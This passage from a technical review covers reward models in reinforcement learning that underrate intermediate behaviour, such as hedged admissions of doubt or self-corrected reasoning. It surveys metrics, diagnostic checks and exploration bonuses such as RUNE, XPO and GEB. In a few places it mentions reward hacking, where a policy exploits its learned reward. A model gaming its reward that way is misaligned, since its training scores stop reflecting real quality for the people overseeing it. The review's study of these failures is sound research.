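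*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to write captions, contains a hand-written penalty of this kind. It counts phrases such as "perhaps" and "appears" and multiplies the reward by about 0.905 for each one above an allowance that depends on the caption's length. The penalty is meant to stop a model from gaming its judge by hedging everything. But a caption that deserves a reward of 0.8 gets 0.49 if it has five hedges above the allowance, slightly less than a confident caption that deserves 0.5. A model that is only starting to flag real doubts could easily use that many.

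### Judges who dislike doubt

There is much stronger evidence that reward models give lower scores to answers that express doubt. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and appended a stated confidence between 0 and 10. When two copies of an answer differed only in that number, the reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even if the answer was bad.

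They then checked what happens when the reward changes. They fine-tuned reward models to score high confidence above low confidence for good answers, and the reverse for bad answers. Language models that trained on the corrected reward stated their confidence more accurately than models that trained on the original one with the same prompts. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the correction reduced one model's calibration error by 6.44 points compared with ordinary training and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. (Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.)

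So a reward model that scores confident answers higher changes what a language model learns. But this was not an exploration trap, because the language model learned to give the confident answers that the original reward scored highest.

*One Bias After Another* tested wording closer to the clumsy admission by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to four sets of questions. Accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% for hedged correct answers, with drops ranging from 9.4 to 30.6 percentage points across the five reward models.

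Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led the RewardBench2 leaderboard at the time, yet on the mathematics questions it scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer without the hedge in 0.7% of cases. It scored a hedged correct answer above a blunt wrong one in 26.5% of cases, so the blunt wrong answer usually scored higher. The bias wasn't universal, since another model scored hedged wrong answers higher in 63% of cases on one set of factual questions.

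Much of the penalty seems to come from the wording. Removing the direction in each model's internal representation that separates hedged from blunt answers reduced the average penalty to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, with almost no change in average accuracy on RewardBench2.

The bias probably starts with the people who label the data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews studies in which human raters marked down expressions of uncertainty and were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes an earlier finding that statements with weakening phrases got negative rewards, which it also links to human preference data. Replacing human raters with language models wouldn't necessarily help. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that all the judges it tested, including GPT-4o, marked down answers that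 expressed uncertainty.

These measurements fit one requirement of the theorem about similar answers, because the reward models usually scored a hedged wrong answer strictly below the same answer stated bluntly. The guessing assistant gives the blunt answer by default.

These studies don't show that the target behaviour scores highest, though. The tests used stock phrases, not a brief, precise admission of ignorance. A reward model that marks down every kind of doubt would mark down that admission too, and would simply reward guessing. An exploration trap requires a reward model that scores a good admission of ignorance highest but a clumsy one below a bluff. People may well judge this way, but the studies didn't test it.

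### False starts that end in right answers

Hesitation can also mean trying an approach, noticing a mistake and starting again. A *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution, can mark this down because researchers usually label its training data by looking for the first wrong step. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) formally states the underlying rule that once a partial solution contains an error, every continuation of it counts as erroneous.

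The rule makes sense when each step of a solution builds on the one before. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) gives an example of the problem it addresses, in which a model can go back to giving high scores after a fatal error. But the rule still counts a solution as wrong if the writer notices the error and recovers. Jia and colleagues therefore leave self-correction out of their main analysis and handle it with a separate adaptation.

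Multiplying step scores together, a common way of combining them, has a similar effect. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes the score of a partial solution as the product of the probabilities that its steps are correct. Ten steps at 95% each give a score of about 60%. If one of the ten is a false start at 10%, the score drops to about 6%, and later steps cannot raise it because no probability is greater than 1.

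*Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He et al., 2025) measured how much this matters, using two sets of mathematics solutions that all had correct final answers. In one set every step was correct, and in the other the writer made mistakes and then fixed them. Three process reward models then classified each solution as correct or incorrect.

| Process reward model | Accuracy on error-free solutions | Accuracy on self-corrected solutions |
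|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

MathShepherd-PRM-7B rejected almost three quarters of the self-corrected solutions. Whether that counts as underrating depends on the true reward. A lower score is fair if the designers want a flawless derivation, but a mistake if they want the right answer. In the second case, the low score could train a model out of checking its own work when it has only begun to do so.

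Yang and colleagues also changed the labelling rule. Under their rule, a step that builds on an earlier error is wrong, but a step that corrects the error or starts a sound new approach is right. A process reward model trained on these labels was better at recognising correct and incorrect steps. When it chose the best of 64 solutions to each problem in the MATH500 benchmark, 81.6% of its choices were correct, compared with 77.8% for the next-best model. The researchers did not use any of these models to train a language model by reinforcement learning, so they did not test how the scores would affect learning.

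The labelling rule doesn't make every process reward model too harsh. In a separate test of individual steps, MathShepherd-PRM-7B marked only 38% of the correct steps as correct. A model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on the Math-Shepherd dataset marked 99% of them as correct, but it also accepted many incorrect steps. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that process reward models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. One reason is that even failed solutions contain many correct steps, so the training data are mostly positive.

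This kind of leniency can still allow a trap. If a model's default is a smooth, plausible but wrong solution and the reward model overrates it, a hesitant attempt at checking looks worse by comparison, even if that attempt is scored accurately.

Process reward models may also score false starts inaccurately because their training data contains so few of them. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReasonFlux-PRM* that most of these models were trained on polished final solutions. The long reasoning a model writes before its final solution looks quite different, since it branches, returns to earlier steps and revises its assumptions.

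To test how well existing reward models judge exploratory reasoning, they used four of them to select 1,000 training examples each from a pool of 59,000, then fine-tuned the same language model on each selection. The language model solved 67.8% of the MATH500 problems after training on MathShepherd-PRM-7B's selection, about the same as with a random selection (68.4%). Using the largest reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, raised this to 77.0%, and to 77.8% when it scored only the final solutions, not the reasoning before them. This is evidence that the reward models have trouble telling good exploratory reasoning from bad, but not that they score all of it too low.

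Developers can limit the damage by using the process reward model less often. The training method in *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) uses it only when the final answer is wrong, so a correct answer that follows a false start is not penalized. In a failed attempt, the method rewards only the steps before the first error that the reward model detects. A sound recovery after that error gets no credit if the final answer is still wrong, and a language model may produce many such recoveries before it learns to recover reliably.

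## Can the trap be spotted before or during training?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its *ranking accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which it gives the better answer the higher score. The test is easy to run because it only needs answers that people or a trusted model have already ranked. But a reward model can get every comparison right and still trap a learner.

This happens in the ten-step chain. Two attempts differ in true reward only if one finishes and the other doesn't. The learned reward totals 0.5 for a finished attempt and 0 or less for any other, so it ranks every such pair correctly and its accuracy is 100%. Yet an agent that starts at p = 0.5 learns to quit. The learned reward makes ranking errors only between unfinished attempts, which have the same true reward, and accuracy tests usually miss these errors because they leave out ties.

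Accuracy also counts all wrong rankings alike. In the three-answer example, the reward model gets one comparison in three wrong, because it scores the clumsy admission below the confident guess. Suppose a second reward model scores the guess correctly but swaps the other two, giving 1 to the clumsy admission and 0.8 to the polished one. It also gets one comparison in three wrong, but the result of training from the same starting policy is different. With the second reward model, the assistant learns to admit doubt, mostly clumsily, for a true reward of about 0.8, while with the first it learns to guess, for a true reward of −0.2.

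Some benchmarks don't test whether a reward model scores intermediate behaviour above worse behaviour, which is the comparison that matters here. Most questions in *RewardBench 2* (2025) have one correct answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model passes if it scores the correct one highest. The order of the other three doesn't affect the result. If the correct answer is the target, a reward model that creates an exploration trap always passes, because by definition it scores the target highest.

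A reward model's accuracy does predict how well it picks from a fixed set of answers. In *best-of-N sampling*, a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest, with no further training of the language model. *RewardBench 2* reports a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and the quality of the chosen answers, across 113 reward models with N = 16.

The benchmark predicted the results of training much less well. The same paper used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, starting from an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, also did best at best-of-N sampling, but training on it raised the average only to 54.5. Another reward model scored 49.8 on the benchmark, but training on it raised the average to 60.2. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already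 found that accuracy tracks the results of best-of-N sampling more closely than those of PPO, and that equally accurate reward models can produce policies of quite different quality.

*RewardBench 2* found that, among reward models scoring at least 49.8 on the benchmark, those that gave the worst results when used to train a policy were built from a different base model than the policy or trained on different prompts. The paper attributes the poor results to this mismatch. An exploration trap or reward hacking could produce such results, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. It does show that how well a reward model works in training depends on the policy, which ranking accuracy doesn't take into account.

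### Reward variance

A reward model can rank answers correctly and still give nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured this with the *reward variance*, which is the average squared distance between an output's score and the policy's average score:

Var = average of (L(y) − average score)².

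Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn independently from the policy. It depends on how far apart the scores are and how often the policy produces each output, whereas accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

Their Theorem 1 says that low variance means slow learning, however accurate the reward model is. The time that policy gradient needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

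Var^(−1/3),

where the variance is the one at the start of training, averaged over prompts. If it is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. This holds for the true reward as well as the learned one. The proof starts from an earlier result that low variance makes the gradient small. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient can't quickly grow once training begins.

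For policies with a separate logit for each answer, Theorem 2 shows that training with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. Training with a second reward model, which gets almost every comparison wrong, can raise it quickly because that model scores one good answer much higher than all the others. Theorem 3 shows that which of two reward models raises the true reward faster can depend on the starting policy.

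Razin and colleagues tested this on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using a strong existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for the true reward. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's rankings, varying how many of the compared answers came from Pythia. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order, so it was perfectly accurate but had a variance of only 0.11. The other five had variances from 0.31 to 0.63 and ranked Pythia's answers correctly 59% to 66% of the time.

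The perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, or passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward worked better than training on ArmoRM directly, but with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. After one epoch, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on Pythia's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but slow to raise the true reward, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

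Variance doesn't reveal an exploration trap, though. In the three-answer example, it is 0.28 when the reward model underrates the clumsy admission and 0.26 when it scores the admission correctly. A developer who compared only these numbers would slightly prefer the reward that leads to guessing. The comparison is more misleading in the chain example at p = 0.5, where the variance of an episode's total reward is about five times as high under the learned reward, which leads the agent to quit, as under the true reward (about 0.005 versus 0.001).

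This is because variance measures how strongly a reward can push the policy, not in which direction. The trapped learner gets a clear signal to go the wrong way. Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out, because it only gives a minimum learning time and doesn't guarantee that a high-variance reward will teach anything good.

### Accuracy that forgives harmless errors

Shang and colleagues tried to repair ranking accuracy instead. Their *harm-aware accuracy* builds on one of the benign errors described earlier, a wrong score below the policy's average. For a pair of answers, the new measure counts the ranking as correct if

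L(worse) < max{L(better), V},

where V is the policy's average learned score on that prompt, estimated from samples. If an example contains several worse answers, all of them must meet the condition. The harm-aware accuracy is the share of examples that do.

In the three-answer example, the important pair is the clumsy admission and the confident guess. The guess is the worse answer and scores −0.2. The clumsy admission scores −1 and the average is −0.54, so the right-hand side is −0.54. Since −0.2 is not below −0.54, the measure counts this as an error. This is correct because the guess scores above average, so training reinforces it.

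But the formula uses only scores, and the harm in this example comes from the overlap in features between clumsy and polished admissions. If their features were unrelated, the same low score would help the policy reach the polished answer, yet the formula would still count an error. The measure also can't reveal a problem that doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy, because it only removes errors from the count and never adds any. In the chain, it is therefore also 100%.

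To test whether harm-aware accuracy predicts training results, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination. They again used ArmoRM as a stand-in for the true reward. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to probable answers didn't consistently improve the predictions.

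Their detailed results also show what a developer would have got by picking the reward model with the highest score on each measure:

| Language model | Largest gain with any reward model | Gain if chosen by accuracy | Gain if chosen by harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.374 | 0.278 | 0.374 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.457 | 0.376 | 0.457 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | 0.281 | 0.236 | 0.218 |
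| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 2.257 | 2.187 | 2.187 |

The harm-aware choice was the best available for both Llama models, no different for Qwen and slightly worse for OLMo.

One reward model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, was the best of all 13 for OLMo but lowered the true reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.945. Its ordinary accuracy was 0.828 in both cases, and its harm-aware accuracy was almost the same too, at 0.854 and 0.850. (A large fall like this doesn't look like the usual trap, in which the policy levels off.)

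Both measures did worse when the researchers computed them on RewardBench 2 examples instead of on prompts from the training run. For instance, RM-Gemma-2B ranked only 39% of the benchmark examples correctly, the lowest of the 13 reward models, but training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with it gave the second-best result. Shang and colleagues suspect that rankings carry too little information about the true reward for any measure based on them to be reliable.

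### Checks that look at the path

A developer who suspects a trap needs to know whether the policy can already produce better behaviour and whether the reward favours small steps towards it. Four practical checks test this more directly.

| Check | Result that would suggest a trap | Tested so far? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N sampling from the starting policy | The chosen answers get higher learned scores than the policy does after training | Often used to compare reward models, but the use for finding traps follows from theory |
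| Scoring a demonstration and partial versions of it | Partial versions score below the default although they are no worse | Robotics researchers have tested scores in similar ways, but not as a sign of a trap |
| Training a fresh agent on the frozen reward | The new agent gets stuck although the original one did well | Yes, in simulations, where it exposed failures whose causes are partly unclear |
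| Training from several starting policies | A more advanced policy reaches the target and a weaker one doesn't | Yes, for comparing reward models, but not for finding traps |

Best-of-N sampling shows whether the policy can already produce the target behaviour and whether the reward model ranks it highest. In the three-answer example, 64 samples contain at least one polished admission 96% of the time, and the reward model ranks it highest. After training on the same reward, the assistant only guesses and scores −0.2 under the learned reward, while the best of 64 samples from the untrained policy nearly always scores 1.

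This comparison should use learned scores, because poor true quality after training could also result from reward hacking. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), for example, three kinds of reward model did similarly well at best-of-N sampling, but two of them quickly degraded the policy under PPO. A policy that hacks its reward gets high learned scores, whereas a trapped one scores lower than its own lucky samples did before training. A policy that has stalled on a mediocre answer also scores lower than those samples, so the check shows that training missed higher-scoring behaviour but not why.

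The check is also uninformative if the target is too rare. In the chain at p = 0.5, even 1,000 attempts would include a finished one only about 62% of the time. A good result before training also doesn't rule out a trap in the reward model, since best-of-N sampling never uses the scores of intermediate answers to change the policy.

A developer can fill that gap without any training by scoring partial versions of a demonstration. They take an example of the target behaviour, make versions that stop early or do the job less well, and compare their scores with the default's. In the chain, this comparison exposes the error, because an attempt that stops after three advances scores −0.15 and quitting at once scores 0, although both are truly worth 0.

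Robotics researchers use a related measure called *value-order correlation*, which *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) defines as the rank correlation between time and predicted value along a clean, successful demonstration. A correlation of 1 means that the value rises throughout. In the chain, the running total of the learned reward has a correlation of about −0.45 with time, because the total falls for nine steps and jumps at the tenth.

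This correlation can signal a trap where there is none. It is the same when the chain refunds all penalties at the end of an episode, even though refunded penalties don't change the exact policy gradient. The partial attempts therefore have to include their endings, with whatever reward the agent gets for stopping. The measure also uses only successful attempts without mistakes, whereas a learner's early attempts are full of them.

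*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) provides more realistic material for this kind of check. Its test set contains 1,117 videos of learned policies controlling a real robot, including failures, retries and recoveries, and each video is graded as zero, partial or full success. *RoboReward* (2026) instead creates partial successes and failures artificially from a collection of mostly successful demonstrations.

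Some evidence suggests that accurate progress scores matter for training. *RoboReward* compared reward models at different stages of their own training and found a correlation of 0.83 between the accuracy of their progress scores on unseen episodes and the results of reinforcement learning. Accuracy here means closeness to the correct score, so errors on partly completed tasks count. This result is much more encouraging than those for ranking accuracy, but it comes from closely related reward models on one set of robot tasks.

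*Event2Reward* (2026) describes a model that ranked successful attempts above failed ones 98% of the time on four tasks. Yet robots trained with it averaged only 19.4% on a measure of performance over the course of training, compared with 36.7% for robots trained with a version that had learned about relations between stages of progress. The training reward came from a separate output that estimated progress at each moment, and ranking whole attempts well didn't guarantee that this output was useful. Conversely, *LEMUR* (2026) points out that a reward model's scores for individual states can correlate well with the true reward even if it ranks whole behaviours in the wrong order.

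For language models, the hard part is choosing the partial versions. Cutting a polished admission in half may produce text that no learner would write. Samples from the policy are safer, because Razin and colleagues found that reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but inaccurate on the policy's own tended to train the policy poorly. The developer also has to know whether the network represents the partial version and the target similarly. The overlap score that Deng and colleagues computed from internal representations might help, but nobody seems to have combined it with a check of a learned reward.

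### Training more than once

The remaining two checks need full training runs, which take a lot of compute. Each PPO run in *RewardBench 2* took two days on 16 GPUs, while scoring a typical eight-billion-parameter reward model on the benchmark took about eight minutes.

When a reward model has learned alongside an agent, it is worth training a fresh agent on the finished reward, because the original agent's good behaviour can hide the reward's faults. The original agent may have learned the early steps while the reward model was still different. In the HalfCheetah experiments described earlier, the original agents kept looking better as the frozen rewards became worse at training new ones. McKinney and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should routinely include retraining when they evaluate learned rewards. They add that a reward that can't train a new agent is hardly a learned reward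 function, only part of a method for producing one particular policy.

When retraining fails, the new agent may have found an overrated state, as some did in the two-room grid, or it may have got stuck before reaching good behaviour. Comparing its score under the learned reward with the original agent's helps to tell these apart. A new agent that scores higher has probably found an overrated state, while one that scores lower has failed to reach behaviour that the reward rates more highly.

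Varying the starting policy can show whether the trap depends on where training starts. In the chain, an agent trained on the same learned reward moves towards quitting if it starts at p = 0.7 and towards the goal if it starts at p = 0.8. In the three-answer example, a policy that starts with 20% polished admissions, 35% clumsy ones and 45% guesses does learn the polished answer, even though the clumsy one still scores −1. A developer could create such starting points by training briefly on demonstrations or by using copies of the policy saved at different stages of an earlier run.

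Razin and colleagues compared starting policies with four public reward models and found that the best reward model to train with varied from one policy to another, as it did in the experiments on harm-aware accuracy. Neither group looked for traps, and a difference between starting policies doesn't prove that there is one, because a difficult task with a correct reward can also be easy for a strong starting policy and almost impossible for a weak one.

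The only way to confirm that the reward is causing a trap is to change the reward and compare the results. *CriticHack* (2026) shows how to set up this comparison, though the error it found was overrating rather than underrating. Robots learned a drawer-opening task from the same starting policy, with either a learned reward or the true one. The learned reward produced 9.2 percentage points more failures in which the robot acted on the wrong object. Because the task, layout and training method were the same, the reward must have caused the difference. To test for a trap, a developer would instead correct only the learned scores for intermediate behaviour and compare runs with and without the correction, as the navigation experiment did with its hand-written penalty for falls.

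### Warning signs during a run

Developers can also check a reward model while it trains the policy, if they can judge some of the outputs independently. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared two rewards, using an answer key to record the true correctness of all 25,600 samples in each run. One reward undervalued correct answers about twice as much as the other. The same kind of record could reveal a trap if it also covered partly correct answers and tracked clumsy correct answers separately, since an average over all correct answers could hide low scores for the clumsy ones.

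Average rewards alone can make an exploration trap look like reward hacking. In the three-answer example, the average learned score rises from −0.54 to about −0.28 by time 10, while the average true reward falls from 0.36 to about −0.08. But under reward hacking, the outputs with the highest learned score should become more common. Here those outputs are the polished admissions, and their share falls from 5% to 0.8% over the same period.

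A developer could therefore track how often the policy produces outputs that score close to the best seen so far. If these outputs become rarer while the average score rises, training is moving the policy away from behaviour that the reward model scores higher. This check needs almost no extra computation because the scores are already available, but it is based only on the theory. It can't work if the target behaviour never appears in the samples. It would also give a warning when a policy stalls on a mediocre answer under an accurate reward, and in that case raising the intermediate scores could make the problem worse.

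## When does an exploration bonus get the agent out?

An exploration bonus, which rewards unfamiliar or uncertain behaviour, can help a trapped agent in two ways. If the reward model is fixed, the bonus can make up for the low scores on the way to the target, until the agent reaches behaviour that scores well without the bonus. If people are still labelling what the agent does, the bonus can also lead the agent to try underrated behaviour, and their labels can then correct the reward model.

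The first job requires a high learned score for the target, because otherwise the agent leaves again once the bonus is gone. The target must also be close enough for the agent to reach while the bonus lasts. The second job can succeed even if the target's score is wrong at first, but only if labelling continues. If the reward model is frozen, clumsy admissions keep the same score no matter how many the agent produces.

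### How large and for how long

In the ten-step chain, a bonus of b for each advance reduces the penalty from 0.05 to 0.05 − b. The slope of the expected reward becomes

10p^9 − (0.05 − b)(1 + 2p + 3p^2 + … + 10p^9).

At p = 0.5, the first term is about 0.0195 and the long bracket is about 3.98, so the slope is positive only if b exceeds about 0.045. With a bonus of 0.04, which removes four fifths of the penalty, the agent still learns to quit.

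The required bonus shrinks as the agent improves, from about 0.033 at p = 0.6 to 0.009 at p = 0.7, and above about p = 0.73 the agent needs none. If the bonus disappears before that point, the agent falls back.

Suppose the agent follows exact gradients on its logit with a learning rate of 0.01. Getting from p = 0.5 to 0.73 takes about 11,000 updates with a constant bonus of 0.046, about 5,000 with 0.05 and about 1,000 with 0.1. Designers usually make the bonus shrink over time, so the agent must escape the trap before the bonus gets too small. If the bonus starts at 0.1 and halves every 1,000 updates, p rises to a little above 0.6 and then falls back towards zero. If it halves every 2,000 updates, the agent escapes.

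An exploration bonus gives no lasting help if the learned reward scores the target behaviour itself badly. With a penalty of 0.2 per advance, finishing would earn a total of −1, and an agent that had learned to finish because of a bonus would start to unlearn it when the bonus ended.

In the three-answer policy, the bonus has to go to the clumsy admission. A bonus of 0.8 would raise its score from −1 to −0.2, the same as the guess, which is enough to let the policy reach the polished admission. A bonus of 0.4 would raise it only to −0.6, and the policy would still end up guessing. A bonus for rarity would hardly favour clumsy admissions here, because they start out slightly more common than guesses. It would help more in the version where the assistant guesses 90% of the time.

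The best evidence that a bonus can do the first job comes from MysteryPath, where two novelty bonuses restored learning even though the hand-written penalty for falls stayed in place. Nobody seems to have repeated that comparison with a frozen reward model that learned the penalty from human judgements.

### What new labels can correct

The second job depends on how often the agent still produces the underrated behaviour. At p = 0.5, one attempt in 64 stops after exactly five advances. Judges need about 260 of these attempts to notice the chain's penalty, so collecting enough takes about 17,000 episodes. An agent that has fallen to p = 0.2 would need about a million episodes, and one that a bonus has raised to p = 0.8 would need about 4,000.

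The labels don't have to remove the whole error. The largest penalty an agent can overcome without a bonus rises from 0.005 at p = 0.5 to almost 0.017 at p = 0.6 and about 0.041 at p = 0.7. So a bonus too short-lived to free the agent by itself may still greatly reduce how much of the error the labels have to correct.

### Bonuses for unfamiliar situations

The oldest bonuses take no account of human judgements. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, describe several kinds:

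- **Counts.** The agent earns more in states it has seldom visited.
- **Prediction error.** A model predicts what the agent will see next, and the agent earns more when the prediction is wrong. In another version, a network tries to imitate the output of a fixed random network, which it does badly on unfamiliar inputs.
- **Disagreement about the future.** Several models predict the next state, and the agent earns more where their predictions differ.
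- **Distance.** The agent earns more in states that lie far from the nearest ones it has already seen.

These bonuses fade with experience. In the chain, the agent makes the first advance far more often than the tenth, so a count-based bonus shrinks fastest at the early steps, where the penalties hold the agent back most.

They also don't take the reward model's uncertainty into account. A robot arm can keep reaching unfamiliar positions that have nothing to do with opening a drawer. Liang and colleagues therefore proposed a bonus that comes from the reward model itself.

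### Disagreement between reward models

Their method, called RUNE, works as follows:

1. Train three reward models on the same comparisons, each from a different random start and with different batches of data.
2. Use the average of their scores as the learned reward and the standard deviation as the bonus.
3. Train the agent on the average plus β_t times the standard deviation. The weight β_t starts at 0.05 and shrinks by a fixed percentage at each training step.
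4. At regular intervals, show a teacher pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, refit the reward models to the teacher's choices and recalculate the rewards for all stored experience.

A large standard deviation suggests that the teacher has given little information about that behaviour. Adding the standard deviation to the average score is the reverse of the ensemble pessimism described earlier. In the example with four reward models, taking the lowest score gave the clumsy admission −1, whereas adding one standard deviation to the average would give it about 2.0.

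Liang and colleagues tested RUNE on simulated robot tasks, using a program that knew the true reward as the teacher. They added RUNE to two existing methods and varied the number of comparisons. The average success rate rose in 12 of 14 settings and stayed at 100% in the other two. Success at closing a door rose from 80% to 100% with 500 comparisons, and success at unlocking a door rose from 66% to 80% with 5,000. Each figure averages only five runs, and results sometimes varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 40 points for unlocking the door.

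Ordinary novelty bonuses also made learning faster, but RUNE did better in every task the researchers compared. The rewards learned with RUNE were also closer to the true reward than those learned without it, and became accurate sooner. This is evidence that the bonus does the second job. The experiments provide little evidence about the first, because the teacher kept supplying labels in the runs with and without the bonus, and the researchers didn't check whether underrated steps had been holding the agents back.

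RUNE's bonus was also small. The reward models only output scores between −1 and 1, so the bonus could not exceed about 0.06 per step. Its weight halved every 700 to 70,000 training steps, depending on the setting.

A more basic weakness of disagreement is that it doesn't reveal errors the reward models share. If all four models score the clumsy admission at −1, the standard deviation is zero and the agent gets no bonus. This could happen because models trained on the same human labels are likely to learn the same bias against hedging.

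### Optimism in language-model training

Language models rarely find a new kind of good answer by sampling from their usual ones. In ordinary online training, developers alternate between fitting a reward and updating the policy, and they keep adding comparisons of the current policy's own answers (*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). The answers the judges see therefore depend entirely on chance and on what the policy is already likely to give.

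Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, proved how badly this can go with only two possible answers. They studied an online version of DPO, which needs no separate reward model. If the reference policy gives the better answer rarely enough, then with constant probability every policy that the method produces in the first

½ · e^(1/(8β))

rounds stays at least 1/8 short of the best value, where β is the weight of the KL penalty. For β = 0.02 this is about 260 rounds, and for β = 0.01 it is about 134,000. A smaller β leaves the policy freer to move to the better answer, but the policy can't move there before it has discovered that the answer is better.

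In 2024, three groups independently proposed similar remedies, called XPO, VPO and SELM. All three are *optimistic*, meaning that they rate uncertain answers generously. VPO, introduced in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024), does this while fitting the reward. Many rewards fit a limited set of comparisons about equally well, and VPO favours those under which the best policy would score highest.

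If no judge has yet seen a clumsy admission, an optimistic fit can give it a high score without contradicting any label. The policy then tries it, and the judges compare it with a guess. If they prefer the guess, the score comes down; otherwise, the optimism was justified. But if clumsy admissions already lose in the existing comparisons, perhaps because the judges dislike hedging, an optimistic fit can't raise the score much without contradicting those labels.

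XPO, a method from Xie and colleagues, adds just one term to the DPO objective. In each round, the judge compares one answer from the current policy with one from the reference model, and the added term lowers the probability of the reference model's answers. Xie and colleagues proved that XPO finds a nearly optimal policy even if the reference model doesn't already give good answers. In a preliminary experiment, it matched other versions of DPO with far fewer comparisons.

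However, the extra term does not depend on which direction is better. For a linear softmax policy, its average effect is zero while the policy still matches the reference. Once they differ, the term pushes the policy further in the direction its average features have already moved. If early labels have nudged the assistant towards guessing, the term nudges it further that way. Only new labels can reverse this, so XPO depends on the second job.

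### A bonus that cancels itself

Optimistic methods often start from the same general formula. They choose the reward that minimises

fitting error − κ · (highest attainable expected reward − β · KL),

where κ sets the strength of the optimism. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, proved that this bonus has no effect at all on which policies result (their Lemma 3.1). The argument takes four steps:

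1. For any reward r, the best policy π under the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β), where π_ref is the reference policy.
2. Turning this around, every reward has the form r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + C, where C is the same number for all answers to a prompt.
3. If we put this reward into the bonus, the logarithms cancel against the KL penalty, and the highest attainable value is exactly C.
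4. The number C doesn't affect any comparison between two answers, and it doesn't affect the best policy either.

If β = 1, the reference model gives polished admissions 5% of the time, and the reward scores them at 2 and everything else at 0, then the best policy gives them 28% of the time and attains a value of 0.28. Subtracting 0.28 from every score leaves the predicted preferences and the best policy unchanged but reduces the bonus to zero, because the bonus only measured how high the scores were overall.

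Li, Oh and Li also studied other ways of penalising distance from the reference model. With two common alternatives, the forward KL divergence and the Hellinger distance, the bonus does have an effect, but it discourages exploration. The bonus is largest when the policy equals the reference, so it pulls the policy back towards the reference model's answers.

This criticism applies to the general formula more than to the methods people use. SELM subtracts the average reward of the reference model's answers, and VPO requires the reward to average zero over a fixed set of answers. A baseline like this fixes C and reduces the bonus to a term that lowers the probability of the baseline answers. Li, Oh and Li accept that these adaptations can work, but they object that they depend on the ordinary KL penalty and that VPO's implementation doesn't meet its own requirement. Its baseline consists of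 answers that judges rejected, and their rewards need not average zero.

Their replacement, the *general exploratory bonus* (GEB), adds a correction that depends on the reference model. For the ordinary KL penalty, the simplest version subtracts the average probability that the policy gives to the reference model's answers. This penalises each answer in proportion to how often the reference model gives it, so familiar answers are discouraged most. It needs no extra samples. In practice, the researchers apply it only to rejected answers, to avoid making preferred ones less likely.

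The researchers trained two language models for three rounds, using a reward model in place of human judges, and measured how often the trained models beat the original model.

| Method, with the ordinary KL penalty | Win rate, Mistral-Instruct-v0.3 | Win rate, Llama-3-8B-SFT |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without a bonus | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| The original formula | 78.42% | 73.11% |
| SELM | 77.56% | 74.19% |
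| XPO | 79.71% | 72.40% |
| VPO | 78.57% | 71.61% |
| GEB (three versions) | 79.71–81.00% | 74.34–74.98% |

The original formula gave the same results as no bonus, as the lemma requires. With the Hellinger distance, it did worse than no bonus for both models. GEB beat plain DPO by only one to three percentage points, and the variety of wording in its answers hardly changed.

The gains were larger where good answers were rare. The researchers removed every mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-7B could solve in two attempts and trained it on the remaining 12,000. Given 16 attempts at each test problem, the model trained with DPO solved an average of 56.9% of the problems across three benchmarks, and the models trained with the three versions of GEB solved between 61.9% and 62.8%. This suggests that a bonus can help a model find answers it seldom gives. But an answer checker supplied the labels,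 so the experiment doesn't show that GEB can overcome a reward model that underrates intermediate answers.

### Comparisons that teach something

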